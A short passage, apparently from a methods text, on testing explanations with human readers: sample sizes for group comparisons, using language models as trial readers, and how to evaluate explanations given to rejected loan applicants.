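If the text is meant to teach, the test needs to have people do tasks without help before and after reading it, and ideally again some weeks later. It also needs enough people. As a rule of thumb, comparing two groups takes about 16/d² people in each, where d is the difference in standard deviations. The difference between the predicted contrast and the one-sided texts was 0.35, which requires about 130 people per group, close to what the experiment had. Detecting a difference of 0.2 between a text and its placebo would require about 400 per group.

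Language models can serve as cheap trial readers. A trial with them would show, for example, if a task is so hard that always giving the same answer scores best. The test then needs to be run with the people who will receive the texts.

Some readers, such as rejected loan applicants, don't make the decision. They have nothing to accept or override, so agreement with the predictive model would be the wrong measure. Evaluators could instead ask applicants which reasons counted against them and what they would change before applying again. The evaluators could then check those reasons against the record and run the changed applications through the predictive model.
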